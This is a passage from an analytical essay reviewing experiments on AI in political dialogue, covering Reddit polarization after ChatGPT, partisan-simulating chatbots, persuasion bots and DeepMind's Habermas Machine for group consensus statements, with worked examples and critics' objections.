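A more worrying possibility is that AI makes political talk milder while the two sides move further apart. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for this in 6.9 million posts and comments on Reddit's largest political forum. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The researchers compared the three months before that date with the three months after it, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier, in case political talk always shifts in winter:

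effect = (change after November 30, 2022) − (change after November 30, 2021)

To measure ideology, the researchers counted phrases that one party uses more than the other in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, each by about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most comments are so close to the middle that a shift of this size would move a typical one into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments on both sides also became slightly less toxic and less hostile.

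The design can't fully separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events that winter. The midterm elections, for example, took place three weeks before the release, although Wang and colleagues found no similar shift when they moved the start date to other points, including three weeks earlier. The measure of ideology is also crude, because an AI that writes long, formal comments may use more of the phrases politicians use without expressing a more extreme opinion. The researchers also stress that the results describe what people posted, not what they believed.

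The researchers also couldn't see who had used ChatGPT. They inferred it with a detection program that gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human, even though about three quarters of the months in the sample came before ChatGPT existed. The main comparison before and after the release doesn't depend on this program, but the researchers' explanation does. They found that comments that looked AI-assisted leaned toward the position of whatever they were replying to. This reinforced the shared view among people on the same side and brought opponents' positions closer, but the reinforcing effect was stronger.

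If this explanation is right, the Reddit result applies mainly to people who use AI to talk to their own side. An AI mediator that brings opponents together might have the opposite effect, but the agreement might not be real. Language models tend to be agreeable, so they could make a reply sound closer to the opponent's view than its sender is.

Huq and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence that tone can improve without opinions getting closer, because the researchers controlled who had AI help. With the individual assistant, messages became slightly more positive, but the groups moved further apart in opinion. The relational assistant made messages more positive and the groups more mixed. Both assistants used the same model, so the developer's instructions may matter more than whether people use AI at all.

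### Civility without convergence

Many people who build these systems don't want to change anyone's opinion. Argyle and colleagues found it reassuring that views on gun laws didn't change, because it suggested that an AI can improve a conversation without manipulating the people in it. Dan Stone, an economist who uses Sway in his classes at Bowdoin College, says in *Professor Dan Stone Encourages Healthy Disagreement at Bowdoin* (Jones) that its purpose is respect and understanding, not changing minds. *The Disagreement Lab* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) likewise reports that success in Sway means understanding the other person's reasoning. Cullen says that close to half of participants are surprised by the quality of the other side's arguments.

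This is a reasonable aim, but it determines what counts as evidence. Of the six tests for real agreement, the most relevant here is accurate understanding of the other side. A participant who says she understands her opponent may be wrong, and Sway's quizzes check understanding more directly. Its developers could compare the scores of students who had Guide in their conversations with the scores of students who didn't. That would be much better evidence of understanding than the share of students who gave up extreme views.

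Civility also has drawbacks. Carlson warns that a mediator that smooths over differences may present a baseless claim as the equal of a well-supported one. In a comment on Cullen and DiBella's article, Patrick Lin asks why anyone should work toward mutual understanding with a person who argues that some group is subhuman. The two sides in the Colorado dialogue on HIV policy needed a long confrontation before they made progress, and an AI that softened every message might have held them back.

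It is also unclear how much AI guidance helps people once the AI is gone. Another commenter objected that Sway teaches students to disagree only by text, where they are protected from most of what makes disagreement hard in person. Cullen replied that he expects the skills to carry over and plans to test this. Carlson similarly worries that a mediator can make a conversation succeed without the participants learning why. Li and colleagues' experiment is somewhat reassuring because participants argued better with no AI present, but they did so within minutes of talking to one. A stricter test would bring the same people back a month later to discuss a new topic without any help.

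## AI that stands in for the other side

A chatbot that plays the other side needs only one willing participant, whereas an AI that guides a conversation needs two. The Democrat in the immigration dispute can talk to a "Republican" bot whenever she likes, without the real Republican taking part. This makes synthetic contact easy to offer to millions of people, but everything she learns about Republicans this way comes from an imitation.

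### Five studies of synthetic contact

Lira Luttges and colleagues tested synthetic contact on 3,960 American partisans in five preregistered studies. The conversations were about immigration in the avoidance and choice studies and about the environment in the other three.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 608 from both parties | Facing a bot or a human opponent | Participants would reflect on death for 5.06 minutes on average to avoid the bot, and 9.65 to avoid the human |
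| Before and after | 500 from both parties | Ratings before and after ten minutes with the bot | Other party rated 4.3 points warmer |
| Three groups | 679 Democrats | Ten minutes with the bot, with a bot that debated cats and dogs, or playing Space Invaders | Republicans rated at 29.2, 17.0 and 17.1 |
| Choice | 1,069 from both parties | Five minutes with the bot or the cats-and-dogs bot | 67% against 61% then chose to talk to a real opponent |
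| One week | 1,104 Democrats | Five minutes with the bot or the cats-and-dogs bot | Republicans rated 9.75 points warmer at once, about 1 point a week later |

Both experiments that measured warmth against a comparison group included only Democrats. The evidence that Republicans warm to Democrats comes from the before-and-after study, where Republicans gained about 3.5 points and Democrats about 5. That study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could come from answering the same question twice.

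The participants mostly interviewed the bot rather than arguing with it. The researchers asked them to find out how the other party thinks, and in the three-group experiment the participants posed as nonpartisan policy researchers. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that political disagreement goes better with a bot because nobody is there to judge the user. That may be true, but their evidence doesn't show it. Santoro and Broockman's pairs, whose political conversations did not increase warmth, were criticizing each other's parties, which is much harder than asking questions.

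In the choice experiment, participants chose to spend three minutes either talking to a real member of the other party or reflecting on their own death, and they had to do what they chose. Talking to the bot raised the share who chose the conversation by six percentage points, or about one more person for every 17 who talked to the bot. The effect was clear among Republicans. Among Democrats it was smaller and could be due to chance, but so could the difference between the parties.

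A small effect probably remains after a week, though the result depends somewhat on the analysis. In the planned analysis, the effect fell from d = 0.46 to a non-significant 0.05. But many Democrats had rated Republicans at or near zero, and that method handles such ratings poorly. In an analysis based on the order of the ratings, about a fifth of the effect survived and was statistically significant. The researchers had also contacted people from the three-group experiment after a week. When they pooled the two follow-ups, with 1,467 people in total, they found d = 0.12, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.23. They hadn't originally planned to pool the data, and the pooled analysis doesn't account for how warm people felt before the chat, because they hadn't asked about this in the three-group experiment.

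### Information or friendliness?

In face-to-face contact, lower anxiety and greater empathy seem to matter more than knowledge. Lira Luttges and colleagues think that knowledge matters more in synthetic contact, and that the bots worked mainly by correcting false beliefs.

In the before-and-after study, people rated their agreement with six statements, such as "I am concerned about wasting the resources of our planet", on a scale from 1 to 5. They also guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats' guesses averaged 2.16, while Republicans' own answers averaged 3.73, so Democrats thought the typical Republican was against green shopping when he was mildly in favor. After ten minutes with the bot, the average error in Democrats' guesses fell from 1.68 points to 1.05. Republicans' guesses were more accurate at the start, and their average error fell from 0.70 to 0.54.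 Democrats whose guesses improved more also tended to warm more toward Republicans, but the correlation was weak (0.22), and there was no such correlation among Republicans.

The researchers also had a language model score 4,012 conversations. The partisan bots averaged 2.83 out of 5 for how far they contradicted stereotypes of the group they represented, and the cats-and-dogs bots averaged 1.33. This comparison shows little, because any bot that didn't represent a group was automatically given a 1. The scores for empathy and friendliness are more informative, and they suggest that a pleasant chat is not enough to make people warmer toward the other party. In the three-group experiment, the cats-and-dogs bot was slightly more empathic than the "Republican" bot and about as friendly, yet Democrats who had talked to it were no warmer toward Republicans than those who had played Space Invaders.

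This doesn't prove that information alone would be enough. In the choice and one-week experiments, the bot had instructions to admit where its own side was wrong, bring up shared values, and be warm and self-deprecating, and it scored higher than the cats-and-dogs bot on empathy and friendliness. Nobody has yet compared a friendly bot that says nothing surprising with a curt one that does. Another useful test would be to tell some Democrats the survey average without using the bot. If their mistake is about what the average Republican thinks, a sentence giving the correct figure might correct it better than a ten-minute conversation.

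### Bots more extreme than the voters they represent

Lira Luttges and colleagues put the same six statements to the bots. The "Republican" bot scored 3.08, well below real Republicans, and the "Democratic" bot scored 4.58, above the real Democrats' 4.15. The bots therefore made the parties look much further apart than they are:

gap between the real parties = 4.15 − 3.73 = 0.42

gap between the bots = 4.58 − 3.08 = 1.50

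People still became more accurate, because the bots' errors were smaller than their own. The "Republican" bot was 0.65 points away from real Republicans, while the average Democrat's guess was off by 1.68. The "Democratic" bot was off by 0.43, slightly less than the average Republican's error.

This defense works for a badly misinformed person's first conversation with the bot. A person who already understands the other side fairly well could become less accurate by trusting the bot, and so could someone who talks to it every week and gradually accepts its account of the world. The researchers expect bots adjusted to match real survey data to do better, but a developer would have to repeat the adjustment for every topic users might raise, and some topics lack good surveys.

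### A "Republican" who agrees with Democrats

A developer could also make a bot surprising on purpose. Kim and colleagues' theory is that contact works by contradicting expectations. To test it, they had 1,983 Americans each choose a political issue, write down their position and discuss it briefly with a chatbot. They separately varied the bot's party and whether it agreed with the participant, and compared each version with a bot from the participant's own party that agreed.

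Their main measure was affective polarization, or how much warmer people felt toward their own party than toward the other. This gap averaged 47.5 points at the start. A bot from the other party that agreed with the participant reduced it by 5.3 points, mostly because people warmed to the other party. A bot from the participant's own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly because people cooled toward their own party. Few organizers of dialogue would be pleased to narrow the gap that way. Participants' positions on the issues did not change.

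At least four weeks later, 1,627 of them answered the questions again in what looked like an unrelated survey. The differences in warmth had disappeared. The only clear remaining effect was that people who had met a dissenter from their own party still believed their party was further from their own position, by about 4 points out of 100.

The surprising conversations were also less satisfying than talking to a like-minded bot, and people came away less willing to have political discussions. But the question about willingness was about talking to whichever group the bot had represented, so people who had met a bot from the other party were answering about opponents, while the comparison group was answering about allies. Most people would rather talk to allies, whatever a bot has just told them. The fairer comparison is between the two groups who had met a bot from their own party, where disagreement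 lowered willingness by 0.23 points on a five-point scale. Among people who had met a bot from the other party, those whose bot agreed with them were slightly more willing to talk to that party than those whose bot disagreed.

A bot that poses as a Republican and agrees with a Democrat on whatever issue she picks will often misrepresent Republicans. People who talked to such a bot came to see the other party as 11 points closer to their own position, but it is unclear whether this made their beliefs more accurate. Kim and colleagues present the bot as a tool for studying how contact works, not as a treatment. Used as a treatment, it would reduce hostility by giving people a picture of their opponents that may be false.

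### Who argues which side

A chatbot can also argue for the user's own side. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), some participants defended their own view against a chatbot that took the opposite one. Others had to play devil's advocate, arguing against their own view while the chatbot defended it. Teachers use this exercise because people are thought to find their own arguments more persuasive than anyone else's, and the researchers expected it to work better here too.

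Playing devil's advocate against one's own view with a chatbot worked worse than defending that view. Among 527 Americans, people who defended their own view became less hostile toward those who disagreed with them than the devil's advocates did (d = 0.21), and moved further toward the other side's opinion (d = 0.20). The devil's advocates also reported less understanding of the other side's perspective than people who had written a devil's-advocate essay without AI (d = 0.53). Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing a chatbot argue eloquently for what they really believed discouraged people from reconsidering it. About 17% of the devil's advocates didn't manage to argue against the chatbot at all. A collaborative tone helped the devil's advocates, but whether the chatbot was collaborative or combative made no clear difference for people defending their own view.

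Two weeks later, 350 participants came back to argue about a new topic. Those who had defended their own view no longer showed a drop in hostility, although they were now asked about opponents on the new topic. The devil's advocates had become slightly better at seeing other people's viewpoints in general (d = 0.17), possibly because people keep thinking about arguments they had to invent. But the improvement was an exploratory finding, one of many comparisons, and the matching essay group had only ten people to compare them with.

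A chatbot can reduce hostility, at least briefly, by presenting the other side's case, but it seems to hinder this when it presents the user's own.

### An agent that speaks for real people

The bots described so far all generated the other side's opinions from training data and a short prompt. *GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026) instead used the views of real people. Three Chinese students in Japan discussed how to prevent conflicts in an imaginary international dormitory. The researchers gave a chatbot the students' discussion, their plan and some personal details, and it spoke for them while small groups of Japanese students worked on the same problem. Other groups read the same material in a document.

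This comes closer to Allport's conditions than a chat with a "Republican" does, because the two sides share a task. All nine students who used the agent felt they were cooperating with it, while only one of the eight readers clearly felt any cooperation.

The experiment had only 17 participants, so it could only have detected very large differences between the conditions, and it found none. Anxiety about meeting Chinese students fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale among those who used the agent and by 0.34 among readers, a difference that could be due to chance. In questionnaires, the wish to meet Chinese students rose by about 0.7 points in both conditions. In interviews, however, users of the agent said they were less reluctant to meet Chinese students but no keener to seek them out, whereas several readers said they now wanted to. Some users of the agent had also stopped trying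 to imagine the Chinese students' point of view, including one who assumed that GroupEnvoy "would handle that for me".

The study's accuracy check may be its most useful part. Two of the Chinese students reviewed the agent's 30 replies. One judged that 29 of them matched what their group had said or would agree with, and the other judged that 28 did. In the few bad replies, the agent mixed up the students' life stories or made claims that nobody had made. A panel of Republicans could review a "Republican" bot in the same way before anyone used it, at very little cost.

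### Opinions may last longer than warmth

The warmth people feel toward the other side after talking to a chatbot fades within weeks, but changes of opinion may last longer. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), 811 Americans rated how much the United States should support Ukraine, on a seven-point scale from ending all support to doing whatever it takes to win. The study excluded anyone who chose the middle option, which was to keep support at its current level. A chatbot then had six minutes to persuade the others to move toward the middle.

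A third of them moved toward it, compared with 9% of people who talked to a different chatbot. About a month later, 70% of the participants answered the question again in a survey that looked unrelated, with a new design and a different researcher's name. The effect was still statistically significant.

Walter calls the comparison chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to make people more confident in the opinion they already had. It may have kept some people from changing their minds, so the difference between the two groups probably exaggerates the effect of persuasion. The persuasive chatbot did not make its users warmer toward people who disagreed with them, though they said they understood such people better.

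In a second trial, on immigration, Walter compared the chatbot with human persuaders, who earned a dollar if they succeeded, and with a written list of the same arguments. All three moved people by similar amounts, and the differences could be due to chance. People enjoyed the chatbot most, but enjoyment didn't predict whether they changed their minds. Learning something new, seeing familiar information differently and trusting the source did predict it. Whatever change lasted in the Ukraine trial may therefore have come more from the arguments than from the conversation.

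Earlier research had provided some evidence that a chatbot could change beliefs for more than a day. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that short conversations with a chatbot lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But evidence can count against a conspiracy theory because it is a claim about facts. Views on how much to spend on Ukraine depend partly on values, and dislike of Republicans may not depend on any particular fact.

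That could explain the contrast. When a survey repeats a question, people can remember an argument that impressed them and answer accordingly. But their warmth toward the other party may fade over a month of news about what that party has done. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the effect that lasted most clearly was on a belief about where people stand, which fits this explanation. Still, the contrast comes from experiments with different topics and comparison groups, and only one of them showed a change in political opinion that lasted a month.

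If the bots used for synthetic contact created warmth by correcting false beliefs, and corrected beliefs last, the warmth should have lasted too, but it didn't. Either Democrats had forgotten within a week what they learned about Republicans, or they remembered it and disliked Republicans anyway. Lira Luttges and colleagues can't tell which, because their one-week survey measured warmth but not beliefs.

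### Is this understanding between groups?

Walter's chatbot had one set of arguments for people who wanted less support for Ukraine and another for people who wanted more. The first set included the claim that "we don't pay all that much" (0.35% of national income), and the second included the claim that "we pay a lot" (about $175 billion).

Suppose the man in the immigration dispute wants to end support for Ukraine and the woman wants to increase it. After six minutes each with the chatbot, both choose to keep support as it is. A graph of their opinions would no longer show a divide, even though he now thinks the spending is small, she now thinks it is large, and neither knows that the other has changed position. If Congress votes next month on a modest increase, they may well disagree again, possibly with their positions reversed.

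Each person has learned an argument that the other side uses, which may be why Walter's participants reported more understanding. But even though both have reached the same agreement with a chatbot, they have no common ground in Stalnaker's sense, because neither knows what the other now accepts.

The case that synthetic contact produces understanding is stronger when the aim is to learn what opponents think. People can understand a group without meeting any of its members, as readers of good history do. The before-and-after study measured this understanding directly by comparing people's guesses with what the other party's members really said. Democrats' guesses clearly improved, though they were still off by more than a point on a five-point scale.

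This understanding goes in only one direction, however, because the real Republican hasn't spoken to anyone. Hata and colleagues cite research suggesting that members of less powerful groups gain more from being heard by the other side than from trying to see its point of view. When a bot speaks for such a group, its members are not heard. If the Republican also talked to a "Democratic" bot, the two people might understand each other better, but neither would have any reason to think the other understood them.

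### Is the bot a bridge to human contact?

Supporters of synthetic contact can reply that it is only a first step. The argument is that people who avoid their opponents will agree to talk to a bot, the bot will correct some of their false beliefs, they will then be more willing to meet a real opponent, and the meeting will do lasting good.

The first premise is true on average, but the typical person would find a bot hardly any easier than a human opponent. In the avoidance study, the median break-even points were 3.38 minutes for a human opponent and 3.00 for a bot, a difference of about 23 seconds. A minority who strongly dreaded human opponents produced most of the gap between the averages. This isn't a fatal objection, because those are the people who most need a bridge.

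The premise about false beliefs has good support for Democrats on the environment and weaker support for Republicans. It will fail wherever the bot is less accurate than its user.

In the choice experiment, participants were more willing to meet an opponent after the chat, and this is the best evidence for the whole argument. But they decided minutes after the chat, with a partner already arranged and death as the alternative. In ordinary life they would have to find an opponent themselves, and the alternative might be watching television. In the Haifa Minecraft program, children became more willing to meet the other group but didn't report more meetings.

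Nobody has tested whether talking to a bot first makes a real conversation go better. There is some reason to hope it does, because the human conversations in the avoidance study contained no insults, so people who went on to talk to a real person would probably have met someone polite. But if Kim and colleagues are right that contact works by surprising people, as when the conversations in Brazil went far better than people had feared, a charming bot could make the real meeting less effective. Someone who has just talked to a funny, self-deprecating "Republican" bot will expect more of a real Republican, and may be disappointed if he is ordinary and slightly stubborn.

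Hata and colleagues warn that an agent that eases anxiety without making people want to meet could become a substitute for contact. Lira Luttges and colleagues see it as a strength that people can return to the bot as often as they like, and they suggest putting it in news apps and social media. But a person who can talk to an agreeable simulated Republican every evening may feel that she has done her part. Anyone who builds such a bot to encourage real contact could at least offer users a conversation with a real opponent as soon as the chat ends, as the choice experiment did, while they still feel warmer toward the other side.

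## AI that writes a statement for people who never meet

Some AI systems collect opinions from people on opposing sides and draft a statement for the whole group. Unlike a chatbot that plays a Republican for a Democrat, such a system uses the views of real people on both sides, but those people never talk to each other and share only the final text. Google DeepMind's researchers named their system for this the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who sees open argument between citizens as the basis of democracy. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, reports the main experiments.

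### From private opinions to a shared text

The researchers put people into small groups, usually of five, and gave each group a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round on one question took about 15 minutes and had six steps.

1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph with an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model turns the paragraphs into a batch of draft group statements, perhaps 32 of them, which combine the opinions in different ways.
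3. Another model, called the personalized reward model, predicts from one member's paragraph how much that member would agree with each draft. It does this for every member, which gives each of them a predicted ranking of the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as ballots in an election and shows the members only the drafts that do best.
5. The members rank those drafts themselves, and the winner becomes the group's first statement.
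6. Each member privately writes a critique of it. The system drafts and selects again with the critiques added, the members rank the revised drafts, and then they choose between the first statement and the best revision.

People vote only on texts that have already won a simulated vote. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that in the simulated vote, the machine infers what people want instead of asking them.

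In their later article about the machine, Tessler and colleagues say that tests on its separate parts showed the simulated election was the main reason people endorsed the statements so highly. The election depends on predicting accurately how people would rank the statements. The researchers used Chinchilla, a fairly small and dated language model, which predicted rankings better than a much larger general-purpose model because they had trained it on rankings by earlier participants.

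Choosing from more drafts may not help if the predictions are weaker. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports tests of the Habermas method in which language models did both the writing and the scoring. On one automatic score, where lower is better, the method averaged 15.54 with a single draft and 15.55 with fifty. No people rated these statements, so the result is weak evidence of how much a real group would have liked them.

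### Five voters and three drafts

Ana, Bill, Carol, Dev and Ewan, who disagreed about the voting age earlier, can show how the election works. Suppose the machine has written three drafts:

- Draft A: 16-year-olds should vote in every election.
- Draft B: Young people should have a real say in the decisions that affect them, and the right to vote should come with proper preparation.
- Draft C: 16-year-olds should vote in local elections only.

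The reward model predicts these rankings from their paragraphs:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Bill | B | C | A |
| Carol | C | B | A |
| Dev | B | C | A |
| Ewan | A | B | C |

The machine can count the ballots by the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time:

B against A: 3 to 2

B against C: 4 to 1

C against A: 3 to 2

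Draft B wins because it beats both of the others. If only first choices had counted, A and B would have tied with two votes each. In some elections no draft beats all the rest, such as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, measuring each chain's strength by its narrowest win.

Draft B has the same meaning as the earlier statement, which all five endorsed but read in different ways. It wins here because nobody ranks it last. The ballots record how much each person would like a text, so a draft can win even if people understand it differently. The critiques offer some protection, since Ana could ask whether "a real say" includes a vote, but she has no reason to ask if she assumes it does.

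### The system before the election

The machine's predecessor added up scores instead of counting ballots. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, predicted each member's agreement with a draft as a number, u, and combined the numbers for a group of n people with this formula:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

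The developer chooses α, which sets how much the least satisfied members count. With α at 0, W is the ordinary average. As α grows, W gets closer to the lowest score in the group. A draft that four people rate 7 and one rates 1 averages 5.8, so at α = 0 it beats a draft that everyone rates 5. If α is very large, it loses, because its lowest score is 1 and the other draft's is 5. In the experiments, the choice of α made no reliable difference to how much people agreed with the chosen statements, on average or among the strongest dissenters.

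Adding up scores also rewards exaggeration. Suppose four of five members rate draft A 5 and draft B 4, while the fifth rates A 1 and B 7. B wins on average, 4.6 to 4.2, although four of the five members prefer A. An election avoids this because each person's ballot counts once, however strongly they feel. Tessler and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring rankings.

Bakker and colleagues worked with 3,211 people in Britain, in 746 groups. In 40.8% of rounds on questions that had divided a group, the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. To check whether the statements reflected the particular people in the group, the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out. Those members' agreement was 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale, although they thought the statements were about as well written, so agreement depended partly on whether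 a member's opinion had been included. The gap was still small enough to suggest that people who had no part in a statement might accept much of it, which matters if a few participants are to speak for a larger public.

The system's statement can contradict a dissenting participant, as one published example shows. Three people answered the question "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" One said yes, because slower driving would cut pollution, save fuel and prevent deaths. Another wanted lower limits in built-up areas but thought the higher limits were fine. The third was mostly happy with the limits as they were. The system's statement began, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." It then called for stricter enforcement and for teaching drivers how speed affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

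The statement includes the first person's reasons but drops the conclusion they were meant to support. That person cited fuel and pollution to argue for lower limits, but the statement uses them to argue for educating drivers. Someone skimming it for signs that every voice was heard would still find such signs.

### A modest win over human mediators

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In some of the experiments, human mediators also wrote group statements from the same kind of written opinions. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's in 56% of comparisons, and rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased.

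The human mediators were lay people with some training. An experienced professional might have done better, and would normally talk to the parties, which this task didn't allow. The result was 56–44, so the human text won often. The machine's speed advantage is much less debatable, since it wrote in seconds what took a person several minutes. Tessler and colleagues say that speed, fairness and the potential to work with large groups matter more than beating a human mediator.

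People seem to have liked the process. They mostly felt they had affected the outcome, almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and often said they had learned about other viewpoints. Critiques also helped, as revised statements won more approval than first statements, even after the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort people had put into the revised ones.

### How much eight points is

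People can approve of a text without changing their opinion. The researchers also asked people for their position on the question before and after, and found that agreement within groups rose by about eight points on a scale from 0 to 100.

With five people who each take a side, the index works like this:

agreement = 100 × (larger side − smaller side) / 5

A group split three to two scores 20, a group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. One person joining the larger side therefore raises the index by 40 points. An average rise of eight points is a fifth of that, or roughly one switch in every five groups, which is one person in 25.

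This is a net figure. Some people may have switched in the opposite direction and canceled others out, and many may have shifted their views without changing sides. It still describes the result better than saying that groups "converged", which could suggest five people moving toward a common middle, because the index rises only if more people join the larger side than leave it.

In one cohort the share of unanimous groups went from 22.8% to 38.6%. That sounds far more impressive than eight points, but the two results fit together. If each newly unanimous group had needed only one person to switch, the index would have gained:

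0.158 × 40 = 6.3 points

So lone dissenters who joined the other four could account for most of a rise of about eight points.

The result is more persuasive because agreement within groups did not change when participants only read each other's opinions, without a mediator. Something about the group statement, or about ranking and criticizing it, must have made the difference. The statement may have shown people a position they hadn't thought of. People may also have been persuaded by a polished text in the group's name, or have wanted to give answers consistent with a text they had just endorsed. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers found no relationship between bias in the statements and how people's views changed.

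Small as it is, this is more movement on policy than most conversations between opponents have produced.

### People whose views had not moved

Two further results are more interesting together than apart. In 60.3% of reports, participants said that their view had not moved. In 66.6%, they said that the group text expressed their view best. If both figures cover the same reports, the overlap must be at least:

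60.3% + 66.6% − 100% = 26.9%

So more than a quarter of the time, someone believed that their opinion hadn't changed and that a text written for the whole group expressed it best.

An innocent explanation is that a language model can put a view better than the person who holds it, since most people don't write about politics for a living. A participant who typed three hurried sentences about the voting age may be pleased to see the same thought better organized, with a qualification they would have added themselves. This is probably what happened on questions where the group mostly agreed from the start.

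The other explanation is that the statement was vague enough for people to read their own opinions into it. Ana and Bill could both truthfully say that Draft B expressed their view best and that their view hadn't changed, while still wanting opposite laws. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to ask participants separately how the statement applies to a few specific cases, as Liu and colleagues did after work meetings. This would add a couple of minutes to a 15-minute round.

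### Weight in the text

Any system that looks for wide approval could ignore minorities, because a majority can outvote them. To check this, the researchers converted opinions and statements into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. They then estimated how much the majority's and minority's opinions each contributed to the group statement. The minority's weight was 0.29 in the first statements.

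A minority in a group of five is either one person (20%) or two (40%), so a weight of 0.29 is close to proportional. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, which gave minorities more than their share. People who dislike a draft have more to say about it, so revising it in response to critiques would tend to move it toward their views.

This is good evidence against the simplest worry, that the machine just writes down what the majority thinks. But similarity of meaning is a rough guide to whose position prevailed. In the speed-limit example, the person who wanted lower limits could score fairly well on this measure because the statement mentions fuel efficiency and pollution. And although the texts leaned toward minorities, opinions in the groups moved on balance toward majorities. Perhaps dissenters found it easier to accept the majority view once the text had acknowledged theirs.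 If so, the results are consistent with dissenters having been heard or having been talked round.

The weights are also averages, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that they don't protect any particular minority in any particular group. It looks for voting rules that would guarantee such a minority some influence. This is difficult because the number of statements someone could write is practically infinite, whereas an ordinary election has a short list of candidates.

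### Mixed opinions, not hostile groups

The researchers grouped together people who had different opinions on British policy questions, but no history with each other and no community to answer to. But in about half of the rounds in the 2022 experiments, everyone in the group was on the same side of the question. The researchers had also removed questions likely to provoke extreme or offensive answers. This is reasonable in an experiment with strangers, but these are often the questions that divide hostile groups.

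The main findings held up in a later experiment, a virtual citizens' assembly whose participants matched the UK population, so the results aren't peculiar to people who do online studies for money. The machine might still not work between Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland, who would read a joint statement with their own side's reaction in mind.

The researchers also didn't ask participants whether they felt warmer toward the people they had disagreed with, trusted them more, or would be willing to meet them, as research on contact usually does. Such questions would have been odd, since the participants had read a text but never met each other. Nor did the researchers test whether the members of a group understood their statement in the same way. The reported changes in opinion compare answers before and after a deliberation, and Tessler and colleagues mention no later survey in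 their account of the findings. This is a serious gap, because the warmth from the perfect-day conversations had gone three months later.

The case that AI mediation produces real agreement is strongest for private endorsement, because people rated the statements alone, with no opponent to placate and no ally watching. In the Abilene paradox, a Texas family takes a trip that none of them wants because each thinks the others want to go. They would probably have stayed at home if each of them had written to a mediator first.

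### The critics

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra accepts the statistics but doubts that the procedure should be called deliberation. He imagines people in separate pods who make policy by talking only to the machine. This would spare them the friction of dealing with each other, but he thinks the most valuable work happens through that friction, because an angry or hurt reply can show what someone cares about. He also says that without measures of respect, trust and empathy between participants, nobody can tell whether the machine helps people engage with each other or creates an "illusion of consensus".

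The Colorado dialogue on HIV policy supports Sætra's argument, because it made progress only after a long confrontation. If a mediator had collected each side's opinions separately and returned a balanced paragraph, both sides might have been able to sign it, each hoping the other was changing its mind. But most confrontations don't end like that one. His argument needs evidence that friction helps on average, and the experiments on contact support it only partly. In Santoro and Broockman's experiment, pairs who criticized each other's parties became more interested in dialogue but no warmer.

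Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to the premise behind the machine, that deliberation should produce agreement. On that premise, a round that revealed two irreconcilable positions would count as a failure. He thinks this misreads Habermas, who, on his account, asks people to argue with an openness to agreement but doesn't require them to reach it. He adds that Habermas has even called consensus "unattainable". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar criticism by Volpe, who thinks optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own positions through discussion.

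Palomo Hernández also objects to how little the participants do. In each round they write twice and evaluate twice, always alone, and they never have to defend a reason to someone who rejects it. They also didn't choose the topics in the experiments, since a language model generated the questions from examples and the researchers filtered them. He concedes that the machine could just as well work on questions the participants chose.

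Some of his criticism fits the 2022 system better than its successor. He objects to maximizing the group's total satisfaction, which the election was meant to avoid. But his underlying complaint applies to both systems, because adding scores and counting ballots both start from what people already prefer, while deliberation should give them reasons to prefer something else. The machine's defenders can answer that some people did change their minds, and that writing a critique requires some thought. But changing one's mind after reading a well-made summary is a different experience from losing an argument.

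### The developers' reply

Tessler and colleagues concede much of this. They agree that separating people removes the chance to build trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust each other. They consider it an empirical question whether a good proposal needs these things and whether people will stick to it without them. They think the loss may be worth accepting, partly because they expect people who never meet to be franker, and partly because a text-based system could include many more people. A face-to-face meeting is good for those who attend, but its decisions may affect thousands who had no place in it.

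The designers could reply to Palomo Hernández's objection that common ground includes statements of the form "we agree on X but disagree on Y", and that participants remain free to reject whatever the machine proposes. That is true of what the system could do, but in the 2024 experiments its statements used "we" to describe shared values, and it ranked drafts by predicted approval. It would be easy to test whether a draft that accurately describes a disagreement can rank first. If people usually prefer "We believe" to "We disagree about", the designers would have to change the ranking criterion.

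It is fair to call the role of trust an empirical question, but that means the developers can't yet claim to know the answer. The question is also more open for some groups than for others. Trust may matter very little to a housing association that needs wording for a parking policy. But when two communities have a history of violence, decades of evidence link better relations to lower anxiety and greater empathy between people who meet, so the burden of proof is on anyone who proposes to do without the meeting.

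### From five people to thousands

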